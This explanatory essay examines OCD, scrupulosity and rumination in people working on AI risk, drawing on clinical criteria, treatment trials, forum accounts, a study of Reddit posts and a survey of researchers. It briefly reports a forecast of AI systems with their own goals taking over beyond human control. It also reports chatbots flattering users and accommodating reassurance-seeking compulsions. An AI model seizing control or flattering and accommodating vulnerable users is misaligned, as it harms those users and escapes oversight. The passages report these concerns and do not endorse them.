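# Supporting AI safety researchers through intrusive catastrophic and moral ruminations

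## What catastrophic and moral rumination is

Some people who work on or read about the risks of advanced AI cannot stop thinking about catastrophe or their own moral failings. In a composite example, a researcher at a safety organization gets into bed at eleven and opens an essay arguing that AI will probably kill everyone. She has read it many times. She looks for a weak step in the argument, finds one, and feels better for about ten minutes. Then it occurs to her that she may have wanted the step to be weak, so she starts again. By one o'clock she has also reread two rebuttals and asked a chatbot whether they hold up, but she has learned nothing new. On other nights she keeps asking herself whether she took her job for the salary.

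Psychologists have studied this pattern for decades, mostly in people who fear other things, such as germs, house fires or hell. Much of what they know comes from research on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), as does the vocabulary.

### Obsessions, rituals, worry and scrupulosity

An obsession is an unwanted thought, image or urge that keeps returning and causes distress. A compulsion is a visible or mental act that a person does to relieve an obsession or prevent the feared outcome. For the researcher in bed, the thought that everyone will die is the obsession and the rereading is a compulsion. Asking the chatbot is a very common compulsion called reassurance seeking, which means repeatedly turning to people, texts or chatbots to confirm that a fear is unfounded. When a friend helps by answering the same question every evening, clinicians call this accommodation.

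Compulsions need not be visible. A mental ritual is a compulsion that a person performs in thought, for example by rehearsing arguments or reviewing her motives. Such rituals can still severely disrupt a person's life. The case report *Adolescent obsessive–compulsive disorder presenting with internal dialogue* describes a patient whose intrusive thoughts, silent rituals and self-reassurance filled several hours a day at their peak, and who stopped going to school.

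Rumination is thinking repeatedly about a distressing question without reaching a decision. Many researchers use the word more narrowly, for thinking about past losses and their causes, and call thinking about future threats "worry". Both are hard to control, mostly verbal and abstract, and make mood worse. Because they have so much in common, some psychologists study them together as "repetitive negative thinking". The review *Does Repetitive Negative Thinking Influence Alcohol Use?* credits this proposal to Ehring and Watkins. The broad sense suits the researcher in bed, who goes back and forth between thinking about what AI will do and what she has already done.

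Rumination and obsession overlap but are not the same. According to *Obsessive Beliefs, Metacognitive Beliefs, and Rumination in Parents of Adolescents*, rumination is usually verbal and need not come with compulsions, while an obsession can also be an image or an urge, and people usually try to suppress it. Purpose separates rumination from mental ritual. A researcher who goes through an argument because she has to decide by Friday which project to fund is thinking, but if she goes through the same sentences to make the dread stop, she is performing a ritual. She may not be able to tell which she is doing, at least at first.

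Scrupulosity is a form of OCD whose obsessions concern sin, guilt or moral failure. Mathews and Sarawgi (2025), in *From Doubt to Direction*, a review of scrupulosity in young people, describe it as "fearing sin where there is none". It need not be religious. The International OCD Foundation (IOCDF) notes in *What is OCD & Scrupulosity?* that a significant minority of people with it have no religious or spiritual affiliation. Ayoub, Dib El Jalbout and colleagues (2024), in *Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder with a Religious Focus*, point out that some authors treat scrupulosity as covering both secular moral OCD and religious OCD, while others use the terms interchangeably.

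Estimates of how many people with OCD have scrupulosity range from 5% to 33%, probably in large part because researchers count different things. IOCDF estimates that scrupulosity is the main problem for about 5% of people with OCD in secular Western countries, and that up to a third have some scrupulous symptoms. In AI safety, a researcher with scrupulosity might ruminate about whether taking an evening off will lead to deaths, or whether an old paper of theirs helped speed up a dangerous technology.

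### The diagnostic criteria for OCD

Unwanted thoughts and checking are both common, so a diagnosis of OCD needs a threshold. Beyond OCD's *Clinical Definition of OCD* reproduces the threshold in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The person must have obsessions, compulsions or both. These must take up a lot of time (for example, more than an hour a day), cause clinically significant distress, or impair the person's social life, work or other important areas of functioning. The diagnosis does not apply if a drug or medical condition causes the symptoms, or if another mental disorder explains them better.

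Meeting either part of the threshold is enough, so someone whose rituals take forty minutes a day can still qualify if they leave her unable to work.

Another clause in the manual, on compulsions, is especially useful for fears about AI risk. The University of Pennsylvania's *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* says the acts "are not connected in a realistic way" with what they are meant to prevent, "or are clearly excessive". The clause concerns the link between the act and the outcome, so the feared outcome itself can be realistic. An AI takeover may be quite likely, and rereading an essay for the thirtieth time will still do nothing to prevent it. A clinician can therefore apply the clause without taking a view on how dangerous AI is.

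A compulsion is harder to identify when the act is also part of the job. Safety researchers read arguments about catastrophe for work, and this reading does have a realistic connection with preventing one. The clinician therefore has to judge whether the reading is excessive, which requires knowing why the researcher read the same argument a thirtieth time.

According to the Pennsylvania page, 1.2% of Americans have OCD in a given year. *Clinical Correlates of Poor Insight in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* gives a worldwide lifetime prevalence of roughly 2.3 to 3.2% and reports that people commonly go 7 to 13 years without treatment, partly because they do not recognize the symptoms or are ashamed of them.

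### Four states that look alike

Suppose a respected researcher publishes an essay arguing that an AI takeover is likely within three years, and four people in one office read it and sleep badly.

Anna is frightened for weeks. She talks the essay over with a colleague, drops one project for another that would matter more if the essay is right, and after that reads about the subject when there is something new. This is proportionate concern, which can hurt a great deal. Its distinguishing feature is that the thinking leads to a decision and then lets up, even though the fear may not.

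Ben hardly thinks about extinction. He has a deadline and two vacancies on his team, and he lies awake counting the days left. This is ordinary work strain, and it should ease when his workload does. The review *Preoccupation as psychopathological process and symptom in adjustment disorder* distinguishes dwelling on facts from worrying about possibilities. After losing a job, a preoccupied person thinks that there will be less money next month, while a worrier thinks "what if I run out of money and lose my flat?" The review is about adjustment disorder, a diagnosis for people whose reaction to a stressful event has become a problem in itself, so someone who dwells on facts may still be unwell. If Ben still cannot function after the deadline, he too should seek professional help.

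Carla worries about the essay, and also about her mother's health, the rent, and an email she sent on Monday. She has been like this for most of a year. Her state resembles generalized anxiety disorder (GAD). For a diagnosis, the American Psychiatric Association's *Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (2013) requires excessive worry about a number of things, on more days than not for at least six months. The person must also find the worry hard to control and have at least three of six symptoms, including restlessness and tiring easily.

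Dana, the researcher from the opening, shows the pattern of OCD. One or two themes keep returning, she responds with the same few acts each time, and the relief is brief.

The amount of worry does not distinguish Carla from Anna. *Characteristics of worry in Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Hirsch, Mathews and colleagues, 2013) compared clients with GAD to people who worried a lot but did not have it. The clients worried about a wider range of topics, had more frequent and more severe negative intrusions, and held more negative beliefs about worry itself.

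Telling Carla's case from Dana's is harder than textbooks suggest. The review *Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* describes two differences between OCD and anxiety disorders. People with anxiety disorders tend to worry about real-life matters such as health and money, whereas people with OCD have unrealistic obsessions or relatively realistic doubts about things like mistakes and accidents. Avoidance in OCD also takes the form of stereotyped, repetitive compulsions, whereas in anxiety disorders it takes many forms. The first difference is almost useless for fears about AI, because a clinician who takes the danger seriously would class every such fear as a real-life worry and could miss the OCD. The better guide is the form of the behaviour, meaning whether the person repeats a particular act and feels that she must.

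A person may also mistake moral obsessions for conscience. Clinicians who treat religious patients have long faced this problem. They compare the patient's behaviour with what the patient's own community considers normal, and ask whether it helps or hinders the patient's faith. Mathews and Sarawgi cite a study in which about 70% of patients with scrupulosity reported that their symptoms interfered with their religious observance or their relationship with God, compared with about 32% of patients with other kinds of OCD. Yet about 20% of those with scrupulosity believed that it enhanced their religious experience. Similarly, one can ask whether a researcher's guilt improves her safety work or only takes time away from it, and should expect some researchers to misjudge this about themselves. Comparing her behaviour with her colleagues' is less reliable in a workplace where people admire exhaustion.

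Mathews and Sarawgi also look at whether the person experiences the thought as foreign to her values and character, which clinicians call ego-dystonic. This criterion fits Dana's case poorly because she does believe, on reflection, that AI is dangerous, even though she doesn't endorse having to prove it to herself again at midnight.

The four states can occur together. Dana's estimate of the danger may be as sound as Anna's, and she may also face the same deadline as Ben. The features above are reasons to seek or suggest an assessment, but only a clinician can diagnose OCD or GAD. People with OCD usually go untreated for a long time, and an unnecessary appointment does little harm compared with that delay.

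### Why AI safety is a hard setting

Therapists and friends can easily answer many fears by saying that the feared event will not happen. This reassurance often fails with OCD, where further argument tends to bring only brief relief, but for a plane crash it is at least true. Nobody can honestly promise that an AI catastrophe will not happen, and some of the best-informed people think one is likely.

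One of them is Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, heads the Alignment Research Center, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In Toronto that November, he told an audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that neither ordinary people nor a president could stop them, any more than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He added that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

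His figures for the coming year are lower but not reassuring. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives his estimate of takeover risk. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the same month, reports a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The two figures are compatible because such a system could exist without taking over. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosted the lectures, said there that we do not know how to keep superintelligence under control.

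Other well-informed people think the danger is lower, some of them much lower. But learning that experts disagree does not reassure a person who cannot bear uncertainty, and she will probably spend the night trying to work out which of them is right.

Some clients now bring these fears to therapists. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), an October report in The Week, draws on a New York Times article from the start of that month. It quotes Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley who now regularly talks about fears of AI at work. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and that clients outside the technology industry had the fears too. The report relies on accounts from a few clinicians and does not count patients or try to identify who had a disorder. Surveys, including those of people who work on AI risk, provide numbers.

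Psychiatrists have only begun to study AI anxiety. Jo's literature review, *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026), treats it as a stress response that can trigger or worsen symptoms of anxiety, depression and OCD in vulnerable people, and concludes that it is not a separate diagnosis. Some of the review applies directly to Dana's case. Jo wants clinicians to ask whether patients use AI tools for reassurance, and warns that repeatedly searching for AI news to calm down can make people more anxious.

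Other parts apply less well to AI safety researchers. Jo asks the clinician to judge whether a fear is out of proportion to the actual threat, and recommends cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a family of treatments that change habits of thought and behaviour, partly to correct overestimates of probability. That may be reasonable for a patient who believes that AI will take over her whole job. But if a patient's estimate matches Christiano's, the therapist would have to win an argument about AI forecasting, and might be wrong. Help for people in this field has to work even if they are right about the danger.

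### Three treatments, and how to read their trials

Three treatments come up most often below. In exposure and response prevention (ERP), a person faces whatever triggers an obsession without performing the compulsion. Metacognitive therapy (MCT) aims to change a person's beliefs about thoughts and the habit of engaging with them, not the content of the thoughts. Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) teaches a person to let unwanted thoughts be present while acting on her chosen values. None of these aims depends on the feared event being unlikely.

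Jo found few studies of treatments for AI anxiety itself, so the evidence has to come mainly from trials with other patients. OCD severity is usually measured with the Yale-Brown Obsessive Compulsive Scale (Y-BOCS). An interviewer scores ten items from 0 to 4, for a total between 0 and 40. The items cover the time that obsessions and compulsions take, the distress and interference they cause, and how much the person resists and controls them. Conventionally, 16 to 23 is moderate and 24 to 31 is severe; the teenager with the silent rituals scored 27. The scale doesn't measure whether the fear is true, so Dana's score could fall from 27 to 10 without any change in her estimate of the danger.

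Trials often report how many patients "responded" and how many reached "remission". *The Bergen 4-Day OCD Treatment Delivered in a Group Setting* applies the international consensus definitions, in which a response is a fall of at least 35% from the patient's starting score and remission is a score of 12 or less. A patient who goes from 28 to 18 has therefore responded but still has moderate OCD. Elsner, Wolfsberger and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Stability of Benefits of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, followed 120 patients for a year after CBT and found that those who had responded without reaching remission were more likely to get worse again than those in remission.

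The cut-offs also vary between studies. A Japanese trial, *Guided internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, set the cut-off for remission at 13, and *Therapies for obsessive-compulsive disorder* notes that researchers have accepted anything from 25% to 35% as a favourable response. The Bergen study also tested whether a change was too big to be measurement noise, which in its sample required a change of 8 points. Someone whose score drops from 18 to 11 would count as a responder and as remitted, but would fail that test.

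An effect size puts results from different scales into a common unit. The most usual one, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

*d* = (average of control group − average of treated group) / standard deviation

If treated patients end at 14 on the Y-BOCS, controls end at 20 and the standard deviation is 6, then *d* is 1.0. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some papers instead report how much one group changed from before treatment to after. Those figures are usually larger but less informative, because people tend to enter trials when they are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway.

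For the same reason, much depends on what the control group received. Patients on a waiting list know they are not being treated yet, so almost any treatment looks good by comparison. Relaxation training or ordinary care is a harder test, because those patients also get attention and some hope of improvement. A treatment that already works is the hardest test. The same therapy could have a *d* of 1.0 against a waiting list and 0.3 against ERP. Results are also more reliable if the interviewers do not know who received which treatment, as in the Japanese trial.

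When a good treatment exists, researchers may run a non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether a cheaper or more convenient treatment is not much worse. They fix a margin in advance, say 4 points on the Y-BOCS, and compare it with the confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose that patients in the new treatment end 1 point worse on average, with an interval from 1 point better to 3 points worse. The new treatment is non-inferior because the whole interval is within the 4-point margin. If the interval ran to 6 points worse, the trial would fail to show non-inferiority. That alone would not show that the treatment is inferior, since a small trial can fail simply because its interval is wide. A poor treatment can also pass if therapists deliver both treatments badly or many patients drop out, because the two groups may then end up looking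 alike.

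## Case accounts and observational studies

Dana is fictional, but several people have described nights like hers, mostly on internet forums. Researchers have hardly studied fears of AI catastrophe in people with OCD, so the evidence consists of first-person accounts, reports on single patients, one clinic sample and one count of Reddit posts. These sources can show that a pattern exists and what it looks like, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people had the same trouble and never posted. They are also a poor guide to treatment, since people who get better have usually changed several things at once.

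### Szeth and the same few posts

A writer who posts as Szeth on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, had wondered for a while why AI risk affected them so much more than almost anyone else. A diagnosis of OCD gave them an explanation. Szeth thinks AI risk suits the disorder almost perfectly because the stakes are enormous, the outcome is uncertain, and the people who care about it discuss it around the clock and treat inquiry as a virtue.

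Szeth ran through the same arguments against doom over and over until they could barely function. They also kept reopening the same LessWrong posts, and thought they could probably recite one, an optimistic essay about making AI safe, word for word. This gave them some brief relief, but in the long run it mainly kept them thinking about the subject.

They have a more familiar compulsion too, which is checking the front door four times on the way out. The two follow the same cycle:

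| Step | AI risk | Front door |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Coming across talk of AI risk | Leaving the house |
| Thought | "We are all going to die" | The door is unlocked and someone will rob me |
| Feeling | Dread | Anxiety |
| Ritual | Rerunning the arguments that the risk is low, reopening the same posts | Checking the lock |
| Relief | Some, for a short time | Some, after each check |
| Return | The thought comes back, and the arguments start again | The doubt comes back, and so does the urge to check |

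Szeth doesn't name a trigger or a feeling for the AI column, so those two entries are guesses from the rest of the account.

Szeth noticed one difference between the columns. Part of them believes that checking the lock prevents a burglary, but no part of them believes that rehearsing an argument changes humanity's chances. They thought this might make the AI ritual easier to give up. When the thought came, they tried leaving it unanswered, without telling themselves that AI was proving easier to align than people had expected or going over how fast it might advance. They reported that this had been "quite successful so far", but they could not yet do the same with the lock.

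A person can leave a thought unchallenged even if it is true, so the account is interesting for anyone who takes the risk seriously. Szeth took it seriously and therefore doubted that standard ERP could work for them. The trials of ERP are relevant to that question.

The account is thin evidence that the method works, because other things might also have helped Szeth. They had already written that they were better, though not as well as they wanted to be, before they described the method in a later reply. They had also recently learned what was wrong with them. And they had offered up to $1,000 for help from someone with experience of OCD, which led a reader to recommend a person who had once had it badly and now worked full-time on reducing existential risk. The contact went well enough that Szeth offered the reader the money.

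### Other readers and other catastrophes

Two people replied that they had been through something similar. One had feared nuclear war before hearing of risks from AI. They checked the news constantly, listened for anything that sounded like an air-raid siren, and kept going to the window on partly cloudy days. They coped by more or less accepting death, and learning about AI risk later upset them less.

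The other had spent most of a year reading reassuring material, including critiques of forecasts that put powerful AI only a few years away, disagreements with well-known alignment researchers, and general scepticism from outside LessWrong. They also searched the internet for ways to manage their emotions. None of the reading helped, and they got very little done. They didn't think they were afraid of dying, and put their distress down to the absurdity of the situation. Recognizing that they had OCD, staying away from the subject for six months and finding other things to do seemed to work. Afterwards they felt able to think about the risk more critically.

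One person left the thought unchallenged, another accepted death and a third stopped reading. All three say they improved, but others may have tried the same things, stayed ill and never replied. The third remedy is also unavailable to someone whose job is to read about AI risk.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a similar search by someone who mentions no diagnosis, only a tendency to existential anxiety. The poster, a content writer, was worried that a chatbot would take her job and went online to learn more. She spent about a month looking for an article on what most experts believe, but never found one. By the time she posted, she was spending every free second looking up the forecasts of anyone who sounded credible, many of which she felt unable to evaluate. She compared it to getting "diagnoses from about 30 different doctors". It is hard to identify when her reading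 stopped being a sensible way to learn more.

The ritual can also be a way to sustain alarm instead of seeking comfort. A LessWrong commenter suggested that some people respond to a world that seems too calm by making themselves believe in doom for as many hours a day as possible, as a kind of moral duty. This is a layperson's impression, but if it is right, a colleague who watches only for people seeking comfort would miss these cases, because these people seem to be facing the facts.

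In *anxiety about news*, a post on the forum of the British charity OCD Action, punkdonkey described having had OCD for many years and keeping it stable on a low dose of medication. It came back when Ukraine was invaded, as a fear that the fighting would lead to nuclear war. The first bad period lasted about a month.

A set of slides from icbt.online (2022), a website about inference-based cognitive behavioural therapy (I-CBT), describes the same fear from a client's point of view. Her thoughts start with the facts that Russia has invaded Ukraine and has nuclear weapons, then move to a bomb on the United States, a nuclear winter, and the need to start preparing. She lists what made it so hard to pull away from these thoughts, including round-the-clock news, friends who were stockpiling supplies, and the fact that a nuclear attack was possible. It also alarmed her that people without OCD were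 worried. People who work in AI safety offices are likewise surrounded by colleagues without OCD who worry about catastrophe.

In *The Impact of climate change on obsessive compulsive checking concerns*, Jones, Wootton and colleagues (2012) studied 50 patients with checking-type OCD who came to an anxiety clinic at the University of Sydney between March 2008 and November 2009. Fourteen (28%) had obsessions or compulsions directly related to climate change, most often about wasted electricity, water or gas. Some patients feared that their pets would die of thirst, and one worried about cracking floors, leaking pipes and white ants.

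The patients checked taps, stoves, light switches, water bowls, skirting boards and roofs. All of these checks are ordinary in OCD, but the patients' reasons surprised Jones and colleagues. People who check a stove usually fear a fire, whereas these patients were trying to reduce their contribution to global warming or guard against its effects. Turning off a light saves a little electricity, so checking the switch once has a realistic connection with the threat, but checking it a sixth time saves nothing more.

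The 28% figure comes from people with checking compulsions who sought treatment at one clinic, so it is weak evidence about OCD in general. Even for similar patients, a sample of 50 means the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 42%. The study also can't show that climate change made anyone ill. In *Are we becoming obsessed about climate change?*, a commentary on the findings, Brakoulias concluded more modestly that a patient's social surroundings can influence the disorder, and noted that the climate had come to dominate Australian politics. Jones made a similar point in the NZ Herald's *Threat of climate change dogs many people who suffer from anxiety disorders*, comparing these concerns with the fear of nuclear destruction in the 1950s. The case of punkdonkey fits this reading well, because punkdonkey had OCD long before the invasion and the news changed what the fear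 was about.

Worry about a real threat can also interfere with treatment for a different disorder. *The role of eco-anxiety in the presentation of bulimia nervosa* (Runfola and Safer, 2024) describes a 24-year-old graduate student in environmental science who had bulimia. Like a safety researcher, she worked on the problem that frightened her. Her symptoms improved at first with a form of CBT for eating disorders, but after three months her concerns about food waste were blocking further progress.

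### Guilt, impact and the honesty of one's own thinking

Other accounts are about guilt. Several come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has led many people into AI safety. In a five-minute talk at EAGxBoston, an effective altruism conference, a speaker who described themselves as scrupulous gave examples of guilt paired with ritual. Someone haunted by the deaths of farm animals keeps looking for ways to make a vegan diet completely free of cruelty. Someone who feels she doesn't deserve her money devotes herself to spending as little of it as possible.

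The speaker's compulsion was self-doubt. Saying "I don't know" felt safe because nobody could attack it, and the people around them admired doubt. They got the same approval whether they doubted a particular claim for good reason or doubted everything to feel less exposed. They had learned the habit partly from how people discuss things in science and in the rationalist community around LessWrong. Their trust in rules went back to early childhood, when they gave up meat and sticking to that rule made a great deal of guilt disappear. Part of them concluded that the right rules could cure any distress.

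Effective altruism had both harmed and helped the speaker. It gave them things to feel responsible for that they would never have thought of alone, such as the entire future. It also taught them to set priorities, which begins with admitting that some things won't get done. The speaker believed that the movement attracts scrupulous people and concentrates them in one community. This is plausible, but they offered no figures.

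A post about "impact obsession" on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a broader pattern, in which a person values herself only for the good she does. Each time she reaches a goal, she compares herself with someone more successful, so her standard keeps rising. She wonders whether she has picked the wrong cause or whether her work does harm, and she can't go dancing without asking herself whether she has enough energy left to work instead. One of the post's writers is a therapist with clients in the effective altruism movement, and all of them recognized the pattern in themselves.

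The writers don't regard a strong wish to do good as an illness, and suspect that most people's wish to do good is too weak. They think much depends on motive. A person may work hard because she already feels good enough and would enjoy helping more, or because she would feel worthless if she stopped. They warn that living by the second motive can lead to depression, burnout and, in extreme cases, suicidal thoughts. Anyone who has such thoughts should contact a crisis line or emergency service straight away.

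The post's title uses "obsession" more loosely than clinicians do. An obsession in OCD is unwanted, but most of these people want to care about their impact. The worry about having picked the wrong cause is closer to a clinical obsession if it keeps intruding and the person reviews her decision every night to quiet it.

The third account, another LessWrong post titled *Moral-Epistemic Scrupulosity*, shows how careful reasoning can itself become the ritual. It describes a search for certainty in Sufi texts, Western philosophy, Tibetan Buddhism and finally rationalism. The writer practised Buddhism for five years and doubted throughout. During one two-month retreat, they wrote in a journal that they could think of a dozen reasons against anything they took up. After turning to rationalism, they worried about whether they were being rigorous enough instead of whether they had the right tradition.

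They also searched their motives for hypocrisy and self-deception. A few hours of introspection would mostly convince them that they were sincere, but the distrust came back when they were with another person. Criticizing themselves brought relief until they found another weak spot. They concluded that no amount of care would ever be enough. Dana's suspicion that she wanted the argument to be weak works the same way, because however carefully she checks the argument, she can still suspect her own motives.

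This writer reports no diagnosis and wonders whether the right word is scrupulosity or perfectionism. The account and the talk should also carry less weight as independent confirmation of clinical theory than they first seem to. The writer and the speaker both knew the term scrupulosity and used it to make sense of their lives, and the speaker had drawn on a paper about it. People who have read a description of a disorder may remember their experiences in its terms.

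### One hundred Reddit posts

The nearest thing to a count is in *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026). Barkhuff, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology who has lived experience of OCD, searched a popular Reddit forum about the disorder for posts containing "AI" or "ChatGPT". From the results, which Reddit sorted by relevance, Barkhuff took the first 100 suitable posts, leaving out two by people under 18 and two that weren't about AI.

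Thirty-five posts described obsessions about AI, 31 described compulsions that involved it, and 38 contained other conversation, such as warnings not to ask chatbots for reassurance. The numbers add up to more than 100 because some posts belonged in more than one group.

Of the 35 posts about obsessions, 16 were existential, making this the largest type. One poster had been reading the news and feared that AI would destroy the world. Barkhuff's existential category also included a post about machines learning to copy everything that makes people human, down to singing to a child, so probably fewer than 16 posters feared extinction. Other posters feared that a teacher would wrongly accuse them of cheating with AI, or that they had hurt a chatbot's feelings. One poster, whose post Barkhuff classed as scrupulosity, was trying to avoid every company they thought was doing wrong, including the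 makers of ChatGPT, and felt like the only person who cared.

The compulsions were more alike. People asked chatbots for reassurance, confessed to them, or had them make decisions. A 23-year-old asked ChatGPT what to study and even what to do in old age, and said they would otherwise have asked their parents. Another poster's confessions to a chatbot led to a new obsession. They realized that the conversations weren't private and panicked because they could no longer delete them.

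These figures can't be used to estimate what share of people with OCD have obsessions about AI, because Barkhuff searched for posts about AI and the sample wasn't random. Barkhuff sorted all the posts alone, so we don't know whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. The posters reported their own diagnoses, and Barkhuff reworded every quotation to protect their privacy. The paper gives January 2025 as the date of collection, which must be a mistake, because seven of the posts are from 2026.

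Barkhuff argues that chatbots harm people with OCD by accommodating their compulsions. Many of the posters would agree, and one asked whether ChatGPT was making them more anxious. But another insisted that asking a chatbot always got them out of a spiral. The posts can't show how either poster would have done without a chatbot.

### Why people ask a machine

People with OCD sought reassurance online long before chatbots. Karr, a psychologist who wrote about the habit for the IOCDF in July 2026, summarizes two studies by the psychologists Parsons and Alden. The first, from 2022, examined how online reassurance seeking relates to OCD symptoms, shame and the fear of what kind of person one might be. Karr cites it as suggesting that people may seek reassurance online as often as from each other.

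In the second study, published in 2025, Parsons, Alden and four colleagues asked why people prefer to get reassurance from a person or from the internet. According to ocd.app, a website about the disorder, 62 people with OCD and 58 controls did an imaginal exposure, in which they pictured something they feared, then said which source they would choose and why. Those who chose people wanted emotional support and an answer suited to them. Those who chose the internet mostly wanted to avoid the social downsides of asking someone, and the participants with OCD were more likely to say that they feared what would happen if they revealed their worry.

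These are the participants' own explanations, and people don't always know why they do things. Still, the finding helps explain why one of Barkhuff's posters had moved all the strange questions to ChatGPT. The poster suspected that friends now thought the poster was better. A researcher who suspects that she took her job for the salary has a good reason to hide that from her colleagues. If she asks a chatbot instead, they may notice only that she seems calmer.

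People also want more than information from reassurance. In the interview study *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, all the participants described seeking reassurance as a reaction to unwanted thoughts, doubts or sensations, and found it hard to resist and time-consuming. Some were also trying to pass responsibility to someone else. A chatbot can't really take responsibility, but for someone seeking reassurance late at night, feeling that it has may be enough.

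Friends get tired of giving reassurance, which puts some limit on the ritual of asking for it. In a letter to a psychiatric journal, *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD*, Friars and Flynn (2025) argued that chatbots remove this limit because they are always available, stay polite and never signal that the person has asked enough. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) developed the argument in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, using the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a person needs to experience to learn that she can do without the ritual. A source of reassurance removes more friction if it answers quickly, sounds certain, addresses the exact fear, costs nothing and can be asked again. A chatbot can meet all five of these conditions, while a husband might meet two or three.

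Zaboski and colleagues point out that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what people learn in exposure treatment. They expect any effect to vary by product, with a chatbot that hedges doing less damage than one that sounds sure. One person whose posts Barkhuff discusses found that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions altogether.

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) gives the most detailed case account, of a woman it calls Hailey, who had an anxiety disorder and depression but no diagnosis of OCD. She began using ChatGPT in 2024 for emails to customers, on her boss's recommendation. Over two years she came to ask it what her boyfriend's messages meant, whether she would get into graduate school, and whether she and an ex would get back together. She used it several times a day when much in her life was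 uncertain, but could go days without it when her life was more settled.

Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter their users, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, then asked whether it was just saying that. When it warned her that an answer would be hard to read, she trusted the answer more, but she kept asking. A person who understands how language models work may likewise be tempted to write a careful prompt demanding an honest assessment of AI risk. Hailey's experience suggests that this person would soon doubt the assessment anyway. This is a single case, and Armstrong relied on clinical observation and Hailey's own account, without any standard measure.

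Researchers have also tested chatbots on simulated patients. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) pairs five psychological vulnerabilities, including OCD, with six things a user might want from the conversation. A language model plays the user, and an automated judge scores the chatbot's replies. Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* that the researchers ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots and found that the chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns. The conversations had at most ten turns, far fewer than in a night of reassurance seeking, and because the users were simulated, the study could not measure whether the replies made real people better or worse.

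Friars and Flynn, like Jo, suggest that clinicians ask patients about chatbots. Zaboski and colleagues note that standard intake questionnaires leave the subject out, and that patients may not bring it up because they are ashamed or because everyone they know uses ChatGPT. Both reasons could easily apply to an AI safety researcher, who may have a chatbot open all day for work. A therapist will learn little by asking how many hours she uses it, and would do better to ask what she types into it late at night and how often she has typed the same thing before.

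## Surveys of people who work on AI risk

Accounts like Szeth's don't show how many people in AI safety have the same trouble. The most recent numbers come from a 2026 survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org. It covered people who work on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. Greenberg discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that helps people find careers that do a lot of good.

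Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, with the number varying because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. The episode summary, Rodriguez (2026), *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, gives the total as about 80. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

### What the respondents reported

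Greenberg's team gave people a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced in this work. The median respondent ticked six.

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing that one isn't good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
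| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, for oneself or others | 22% |

About half (52%) said these challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. One respondent wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so they almost never feel they have done enough today.

Fear of death is at the bottom of the table, and only about 9% of respondents raised it in open-ended answers. Respondents complained much more about their work and their own adequacy than about dying, although some of the 54% who reported anxiety may well have been anxious about extinction.

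Greenberg said very few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder such as generalized anxiety disorder or major depression. Rodriguez referred to two questionnaires, but neither Rodriguez nor Greenberg named them or said how many people scored above a cut-off.

Some people said their anxiety went down once they started doing something about the problem, even something small. A couple of them complained that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health had no option for saying it had helped.

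Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists whose patients mostly work on existential risks. They described a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which patients are always on alert, monitor news sites and X compulsively, and feel that they can't slow down because time is so short. "Compulsively" has its everyday meaning here and doesn't imply OCD. Someone who checks the news every ten minutes may have OCD or generalized anxiety, or may need to follow the news closely for a job in AI policy.

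Greenberg thinks this kind of checking keeps the fear going. A friend of his is terrified of flying but flies regularly, checking the weather constantly before each trip and canceling if it looks doubtful. The friend therefore learns only that flying is safe for people who check. Rodriguez pointed out that flying is fairly safe, whereas existential risks are not, but she said following every update doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg added that at least 97% of the time, a person who opens a worrying article finds no new danger in it. That number is a guess, and it would be lower for someone whose job is to follow the news.

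### What the figures can support

The respondents chose to take part, and people who find their work painful have more reason to answer a survey about that. The survey was also less likely to reach people who had already quit because of the strain, which could bias the results in the opposite direction. Even without either bias, a figure like 68% from a sample of 80 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The order of the top five could easily be different in the field as a whole.

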